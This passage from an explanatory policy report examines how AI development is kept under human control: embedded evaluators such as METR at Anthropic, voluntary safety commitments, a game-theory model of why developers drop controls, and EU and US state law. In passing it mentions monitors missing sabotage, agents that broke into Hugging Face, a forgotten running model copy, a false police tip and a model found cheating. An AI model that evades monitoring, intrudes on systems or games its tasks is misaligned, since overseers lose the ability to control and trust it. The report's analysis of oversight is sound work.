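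If METR found that monitors miss a form of sabotage because of an unusual feature of a model's design, Anthropic could remove the explanation as confidential. METR could then publish its opinion that the redaction was unjustified, so readers would know that something important was missing but not what it was. This arrangement is much better than a veto, though it depends on METR being willing to complain about a company whose cooperation it needs.

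Anthropic chooses the evaluators. It also pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. It is discussing a trial in which METR and other nonprofit evaluators would use their own funds. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. The present arrangements don't seem to meet that definition. Developers including Anthropic give METR free access to their models, and METR could do little of its work without that access.

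OpenAI's arrangements are at an earlier stage. METR attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, has also announced a first pilot at OpenAI.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

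### Could they stop anything?

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The table compares the powers 杨 reports for US supervisors at a large bank with those of METR's team at Anthropic.

| Power | Bank supervisors | METR's team |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| See internal systems and question staff | Yes | Yes, with the agreed exclusions |
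| Hold the position without the company's consent | Yes, by law | No, by contract with Anthropic |
| Publish findings | Examination reports are normally confidential | Yes, subject to redactions |
| Order a halt to an activity | Yes | No |
| Limit the company's growth | Yes | No |
| Force a change of management | Yes | No |
| Close the company | In extreme cases | No |

The two have similar access, and METR has more freedom to publish. But if METR discovered that a training run was out of control, it could only tell Anthropic and, later, the public.

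Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law at the University of Wyoming, considers this a fundamental difference. She argues that if a company picks its evaluators, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own. She also points out that bank examiners apply detailed legal rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules that define what a developer may not do or what follows from a serious finding.

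Ziegler agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can record a risk the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. METR also has the right to publish, unlike a compliance department, which couldn't have told the public in October that its employer's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic told the securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. Publicity may have encouraged that disclosure, though a company about to sell shares has other reasons to be frank with a regulator. Publicity also works too slowly to stop a run the same night.

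Hill concedes that bank supervision has its own failures. Supervisors didn't prevent major collapses, critics often accuse them of getting too close to the banks, and the cost of constant supervision favours large firms over small ones. Embedded evaluators also risk getting too close to the staff they work alongside. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and almost becoming friends with the people they should criticise.

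Some critics think METR was too close to AI companies from the start. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at Berkeley, adds that METR recruits from the leading laboratories and has almost no duty to rotate staff. She credits METR with being very open about its contract for the Hugging Face investigation, but notes that the contract let OpenAI set the scope.

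Ziegler replies that early access hasn't harmed his team's independence, because developers want to know about problems. That may be true of problems they can fix quietly. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is better evidence that an evaluator with ties to a developer can still criticize it publicly, although nobody outside can know what an evaluator with weaker ties would have written.

Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, points out that financial auditors also take money from the firms they examine. But the law can hold those auditors liable. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what they may examine and who must receive their findings. Anthropic proposed something similar in its June framework for legislation. According to The Decoder, the framework would require evaluators with no financial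 ties to the developer and a system to assign them, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, says AI companies can't be left to assess their own work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation.

### Outside assessment in China

China's ethics measures for AI bring in outsiders as external committee members, as service centres and as the expert panels that re-examine listed projects.

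An expert panel can block a listed project by withholding its agreement, which METR can't do, and the developer doesn't choose the panel's members. But the panel mainly checks the committee's opinion, whereas METR's team can directly examine how a model trains and how the safeguards respond. A service centre resembles a paid auditor because the developer commissions it, though an authority supervises its work.

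Projects that aren't on the list never go to a panel, and these probably include a model like the one at Mara's company. The only outsiders who review them may be the external members of the developer's own committee.

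## What voluntary commitments have and have not achieved

No outsider can order a halt to the development of most AI models, so control depends largely on what their developers have promised. Many of these promises are voluntary commitments, which developers make publicly but no authority can enforce. Leading developers have signed four notable sets since 2023.

| Commitments | Who signed first | Main promise about control during development | What follows a breach |
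|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (16 by July 2024) | To test major new models, including for the ability to copy themselves, and to protect unreleased weights | No penalty |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including those four, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu | Not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below set thresholds | No penalty, but companies must publish reasons for changing their approach |
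| Chinese industry, December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek | To manage risks throughout development and test models before release | No penalty, but signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | To be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | No penalty |

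### What the promises cover

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises, none of which is about stopping a model. Companies agreed to have testers probe each major new model for weaknesses (red-teaming), but only for public releases. The promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than any already released. They therefore required very little of a company that trained a slightly weaker model for its own staff. Officials called the promises a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

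The Seoul commitments go much further on paper because they include a promise not to develop a model in extreme cases. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) also requires companies to assess risks before and during training, though only "as appropriate". But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publishes its reasons. A developer can therefore move an inconvenient threshold without clearly breaking its commitment. More organisations had joined by February 2025 (UK government, 2024).

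Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul. Seven months later it joined 16 others in signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which are presented as self-discipline. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the two texts very similar, except that the Chinese one sets no red lines. He suggests that the government didn't want to appear to overregulate a technology it was counting on for growth.

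The Chinese signatories also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents. In July 2025 a Chinese research network published an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Its passage on frontier risks is about people abusing AI systems, and it drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements. The revision therefore has less to do with human control, even though it contains more promises. The state think tank that led the work planned to follow up through disclosure and testing, which is more than the White House arranged.

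The Paris Call is the only one of the four that commits developers to having a way to stop a model. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. That would have covered the forgotten copy at Mara's company, which ran on the company's own machines. But the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a developer that could only restrict a model might claim to comply. It sets no time limit for stopping a model and requires no drill. Developers also agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer with none could argue that it needn't make any.

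*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first-day signatories. A day later, the Dutch list also included Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, but omitted Sakana AI without explanation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement.

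### How well companies have kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks whether each of the 16 signatories had published evidence of meeting them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

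The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence to award any points. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and some of the signatories mostly don't develop models. The low average is better evidence of a badly designed promise than of bad security, because outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept the promise.

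The White House commitments didn't mention whether people can stop a model, so none of the 30 indicators measures it. A company could score 100% without any way to stop its models. Wang and colleagues also point out that the public can't tell which safety measures companies would have taken anyway. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, so the commitments may have attracted companies that were already careful.

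The latest scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The index covers safety practices in general, not only promises, but it can be compared with the list of companies that pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

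| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for existential safety | Among the first to sign in Seoul | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | Yes (as Google) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− (0.88) | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | No | No |
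| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

According to the institute, two of the seven Seoul signatories in the table still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. One of them, Mistral, signed the Paris Call in November, so breaking one voluntary commitment evidently did not prevent it from signing another.

The existential safety column is the most relevant to human control because it includes internal monitoring and companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. No company scored above a D+ in it. The reviewers were also concerned about internal use. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

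These grades are judgements by people who are not neutral about the danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including all three with failing grades, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the panel may not have seen some of their practices. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their weights and let customers add their own controls. That is a fair point about finished products, but it doesn't explain why the company has no framework for its own training runs.

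### Promises that companies loosened or missed

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but nobody could enforce the agreement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

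The most important promise a company has withdrawn is Anthropic's commitment, in its first frontier safety policy of September 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which promises a delay only under the narrow conditions described earlier. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

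Anthropic announced and explained the change openly, as the Seoul commitments require. A company can't supply the missing regulation itself, and a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But competition is a poor excuse for dropping this particular promise. A promise to pause matters only when rivals are pressing ahead, because a company with no rivals would lose little by pausing and wouldn't need to commit in advance.

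Other developers have also weakened their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework included the exception for careless rivals described earlier. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has weakened its own. OpenAI loosened its rules the year before Anthropic did, so Anthropic can't have started the trend, although one reviewer blamed its retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

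### Why a careful developer drops its controls

An example with two imaginary developers, A and B, shows why competition has this effect. Each decides whether to keep controls that take time and money. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B keeps its controls | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its controls** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
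| **A drops them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its controls, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its controls, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A therefore gains 1 by dropping its controls whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So even if neither is reckless or dishonest, both drop their controls and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

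Suppose an authority fines any developer it catches without controls. If the fine is F and the probability of being caught is p, the expected penalty is pF. Dropping controls is then worth 4 − pF against a careful rival and 2 − pF against a careless one, while keeping them is still worth 3 and 1 respectively. Keeping them is the better choice in both cases when pF is greater than 1.

If the authority detects one breach in four, the fine must be above 4 to deter a developer from dropping controls. A fine of 5 makes the expected penalty 1.25, which lowers the payoff from dropping controls against a careful rival from 4 to 2.75, so the developer does better to keep them. A fine of 3 makes the expected penalty only 0.75, and the developer still drops them. If the authority detects only one breach in ten, the fine must be above 10.

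In general, to deter a breach, the fine must exceed the gain from the breach divided by the probability of detection. If a developer saved $500 million by dropping its controls and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, a fine of $2 billion would just cancel the expected gain. Better inspection therefore deters breaches in the same way as a larger fine. Under a voluntary commitment the fine is zero, so inspection deters a breach only if being caught would harm the developer in some other way.

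It may well do so, because the model leaves out reputation. A developer that breaks its word may lose customers, or researchers who joined because of its promises. If that loss averages more than 1, the developer needs no fine to keep its controls. But reputation also depends on detection, and outsiders rarely see what happens during training and internal use. Anthropic drew immediate criticism when it openly changed its policy, but a developer that left its policy in place and quietly ignored it might have escaped criticism.

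The model also covers only one round of choices. Real developers face the same choice with every new AI system, so each can keep its controls for as long as the other does and drop them for good after a breach. Suppose each round leads to another with probability d. If both developers always keep their controls, each can expect a total payoff of 3/(1 − d). A developer that drops them gets 4 at once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Keeping them is at least as good if d is 1/2 or more, so two developers that expect to go on competing could restrain each other without a regulator.

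Restraint depends on each developer noticing what the other does. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the developer that commits it gets the payoff of 4 twice, and d must be at least 0.71 for restraint to hold. Restraint also breaks down if a developer believes that the next model could decide the race, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds. That belief becomes more plausible the more AI speeds up AI research.

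Finally, the payoffs leave out shared danger. Suppose one careless developer is enough to expose both to a disaster, with an expected loss of 2 each. Against a careful rival, dropping controls is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping them. Against a careless rival, the danger exists anyway, so dropping controls is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and keeping them is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Each developer now does better by keeping controls if and only if the other keeps them.

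According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed, within days of each other in 2026, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

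Such conditions are sensible if the companies believe the danger is shared, but a company that never meant to pause could attach the same ones. The numbers in every version of the game measure only what the developers gain and lose. The public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so even a developer that correctly judged the danger to itself would take too much risk.

### The case for self-regulation

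Developers can act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI tightened its rules on severe alerts within months of the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas a law on the same subject might have taken years and been outdated by the time it passed. Developers also know things that legislators don't. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the leading companies knew which abilities to test for or how to elicit them, and a law written then might have locked in the wrong tests. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk.

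Voluntary commitments can also spread across borders more easily than laws. By the beginning of 2025, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about frontier AI, but companies in both countries had made many of the same commitments. Singer saw these shared commitments as a base that governments could later build on, not a replacement for regulation.

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that such norms often become law. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the later AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. Singer reports that in China, an industry alliance's recommendations and self-discipline pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies had already tried the practices, so legislators could require things known to be possible.

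Giving legislators a practice to copy is probably the main achievement of voluntary commitments. But legislators who copy industry practice will copy whatever exists when they write the law, and by the summer of 2026 the leading companies had already weakened their promises to pause. A voluntary norm is most useful to legislators if they adopt it before it becomes hard for companies to keep.

### Karpf's objection

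Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators was part of a wider plan to slow AI development, which also called for common rules for developers in democratic countries and coordination with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is probably sincere and that each part could be a good idea, but objects that the plan leaves the industry to police itself. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way.

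Like Hill, Karpf objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, and he argues that monitoring doesn't work without it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns the same will depend on people invested in the company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

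The history of the pause commitment supports Karpf's point about revision, since Anthropic did change its most demanding promise when competition made keeping it a disadvantage. The Enron comparison supports him less than he suggests. American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, but it let Enron choose and pay its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A law that required AI developers to admit evaluators but let them choose and pay their own could fail in the same way.

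His claim that monitoring doesn't work without government force is also too strong. METR has since published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, although it had no power to make the company act on them. Voluntary monitoring can evidently produce information, which raises the chance of detection in the game above, but it doesn't provide a way to impose the fine.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

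If neither developer wants to be careful alone, they could agree to be careful together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back what they sell, because customers then get less for their money.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers regard public support for slower development from the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement between competitors.

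Companies that reach the same view separately haven't made an agreement, so the subscribers would normally have to show more than a series of similar statements. But developers say they will pause only if their rivals do too. That is a reasonable offer when the danger is shared, but a company might also use it to invite its rivals to restrict supply. Even a weak lawsuit could lead company lawyers to advise against making the offer.

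Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety without this legal risk, but Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because the risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a warning about an escaped agent or a better method for testing a stop button does not restrict any company's output. Jointly deciding to halt training for six months clearly does, and the game requires that kind of agreement.

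An antitrust exemption could let companies use meetings about the pace of development to protect their prices, or to set safety requirements that only the largest developers can afford. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing incident reports and test methods. It would give much less protection to a joint pause, since private customers can sue regardless of what a regulator has advised. A government-ordered pause would largely avoid this problem, because companies obeying the same order don't have to agree on anything with one another.

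## Rules that can be enforced during development

Developers would not need to trust one another if a government ordered them all to comply, but only if it could find out who had disobeyed and penalize them heavily. An enforceable control is a duty backed by an authority that can obtain information, order a halt or impose a penalty. Such a control needs six features to be of much use while a model is still being trained or used internally.

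The duty has to be definite, such as stopping every running copy within ten minutes, because a developer can argue for months about whether a system is "controllable". It also has to apply before release, since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened in tests and internal processes. An authority needs access to the developer's records and models, and the power to order a halt. The sanction has to outweigh the developer's gain from a breach, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The authority also has to be independent, so the developer shouldn't choose it, pay it or be able to dismiss it.

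The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law these tests apply to. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, apply mainly to the largest developers. The US federal government has no comparable statute, but it used other powers in June 2026.

| Rule | Definite duty | Trigger before release | Access to information | Power to halt | Maximum sanction | Independent authority |
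|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Assess and reduce major risks, to a level the developer defines | Yes for models meant for sale; disputed for models that stay inside | Documents and the model itself, on request | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; no explicit power over training | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes (European Commission) |
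| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | "Extensive" internal use, which the law leaves undefined | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | Yes (state authorities) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | The same | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes (state authorities) |
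| US pre-release framework | None, because it is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | The model | None on paper | None | Yes (federal government) |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | None about human control | No | Not their purpose | Yes, over access to a model | Penalties under export law | Yes (Commerce Department) |
| China's AI ethics review | Obtain approval for projects with certain risks | Yes, before the project starts | Applications and follow-up reports | Yes, over the project | Whatever other laws provide | Mostly no, since the developer sets up the committee |

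Only the Chinese measures clearly give anyone the power to refuse a project before training begins, and that power usually belongs to the developer's own committee. The export controls stopped a model fastest, but they set no standard of human control for developers to meet.

### A stop button in European law

The AI Act describes human control in more detail than any of the official texts from China or the summits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision, lists what the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do:

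1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
3. interpret that output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but it leaves out the overseer's incentives. Mara could have had all five abilities and still hesitated, because stopping the run counted against her at the end of the year. The phrase "in a safe state" improves on a bare right to stop, because the designer must work out a safe way of halting beforehand. But overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can argue for providing less.

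A bigger limitation is that Article 14 applies to high-risk systems while they are in use. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas where a stand-alone system counts as high-risk. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery forms a second high-risk group, which would probably include the hypothetical sedation system from Hangzhou if its maker sold it in Europe. A model that writes code for its developer's own researchers is in neither group, even if it can reach much of the company's network. Europe's most explicit stop-button rule therefore would not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

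Recruiters may struggle to oversee even the ranking software if the company that built it lacks technical information about the underlying model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that builds such software on another developer's model. The company has to comply with the Act, but it may not get the information it needs from that developer.

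Companies were to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the deadline for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* shows. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals (explanatory opening paragraphs) that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a fair reason for the delay, since a company can't test its product against an unfinished standard. Because of the delay, no company has yet had to satisfy a regulator that its stop button meets Article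 14.

### Duties for the most advanced models

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires their developers to protect the models from theft, report serious incidents without undue delay, and test the models, including by attacking them. Developers must also assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

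These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission. A developer must notify the Commission on learning that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This solves a common problem for inspectors, who can't ask about a model they have never heard of.

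The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious concern. Pausing a training run might count as reducing a risk, but the article doesn't mention training. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding by decision. The voluntary commitments of 2023 to 2026 had no similar way to make promises enforceable.

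*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that ignores such a request, supplies misleading information or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, where a developer saved $500 million by dropping its controls, the fine had to exceed $2 billion. A 3% fine reaches that level once turnover is about $67 billion a year. For a smaller company, the fine alone might not be enough, though losing the European market could be.

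How much these rules change a developer's behaviour depends on whether the developer expects the Commission to act. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. That is sensible while everybody is still learning. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's specialised unit. But if developers come to believe that the Commission will never go beyond talks, the maximum fine won't deter them.

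### What the Code of Practice adds

The details are in a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Most of the relevant developers have signed.

The code makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to CSET. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that developers must go through the risk process before any major decision, such as a large training run or a release. Signatories assess and reduce risks repeatedly until each one is acceptable. Under one measure, they may proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable.

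That is the closest European law comes to a duty not to start or continue a dangerous training run. It has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because each developer defines its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable. But here the Commission can examine the developer's reasoning, ask for the model and fine the developer if it has broken the Act.

The code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers must describe in their reports how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so an inspector could learn from a report that a model had been reviewing its successor's work.

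### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside?

A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to deal with the model's risks from development onwards. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that the developer keeps for itself, and lawyers disagree.

The narrow reading starts from the difference between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained program, while a system is the model together with the tools, interface and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to systems once a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but to general-purpose models only once it places them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before market placement or service. IAPP's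 *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Recital 97 partly supports this conclusion, because under it the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the case for a broader reading. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which is arguably what a developer does when it gives its staff in Europe an agent to work with. Another part of Recital 97 provides that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. A model has to be part of a system with tools and permissions to be much use as an agent, so most internal agents would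 bring their models under the Act. Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose. If the narrow reading excluded general-purpose models and the systems built on them, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo considers this exemption too narrow to cover everything in a developer's laboratory. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and he separates the two with a test from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under that law, scientific research on a chemical takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but an agent that helps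 the company use its chips more efficiently would not. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because scientific research can be enormous in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about learning may end up in a product the following year.

The broad reading's weak point is that it depends on Recital 97. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, as Pistillo himself points out when he rejects a generous reading of a different recital. A developer could argue that the articles leave out internal models and that a recital can't add them.

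Much may therefore depend on which internal processes are "essential". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. The broad reading is convincing for an agent that writes most of the code for the next commercial model, which seems essential in the ordinary sense of the word, but doubtful for one that runs a single experiment. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. Pistillo was also writing in May, before the Omnibus changed some of the wording of *Article 2*.

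Suppose Mara's company is in Munich and its model, which it never plans to sell, is among the most advanced. On the broad reading, the early weeks of training are exempt as development, and the Act starts to apply in the third week, when the company lends a copy to another team as a working agent. If the company is in California and keeps both the copy and its output there, the Act doesn't apply at all.

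### California and New York

The two American state laws explicitly mention internal use, so readers don't have to infer it from a recital. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the two laws' provisions on internal use are nearly identical.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, which gives frontier safety policies some legal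 force. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days.

Neither law defines "extensively". A model that 50 engineers use every day surely qualifies, but it's less clear whether one that a single team runs overnight on a thousand machines does. Developers have a strong incentive to interpret the word in their own favour.

Both laws require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other critical incidents, New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. The false police tip was almost certainly too minor to count as a critical incident, but if it had counted, Anthropic's nine-day delay in reporting it would have missed New York's deadline and met California's. Neither deadline would have shortened the much longer time it took to discover the tip.

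California also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Its law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. That might include Mara, but probably not the day-shift researcher who noticed that her model was cheating. New York has no such protection, but its law requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials know which developers to ask.

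The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 2,000 violations for its fines to reach the $2 billion in the earlier example. New York, which can charge $3 million for each violation after the first, would have to prove 668. Bad publicity might deter a developer more than either state's fines, but most of what developers report about internal use is confidential.

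### What regulators still can't see

Kwon and Casper examined the AI Act with its code, the two state laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill two senators introduced in September 2025. They found the same three gaps in all four: unclear coverage of internal systems, assessments that can't keep up with constantly changing systems, and regulators who depend on the developer for information.

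The federal bill illustrates the coverage problem. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it bans only "deploying" a model without complying, which it defines as giving access to somebody outside the company. A developer that never released its model could refuse to cooperate for years without breaking any enforceable rule.

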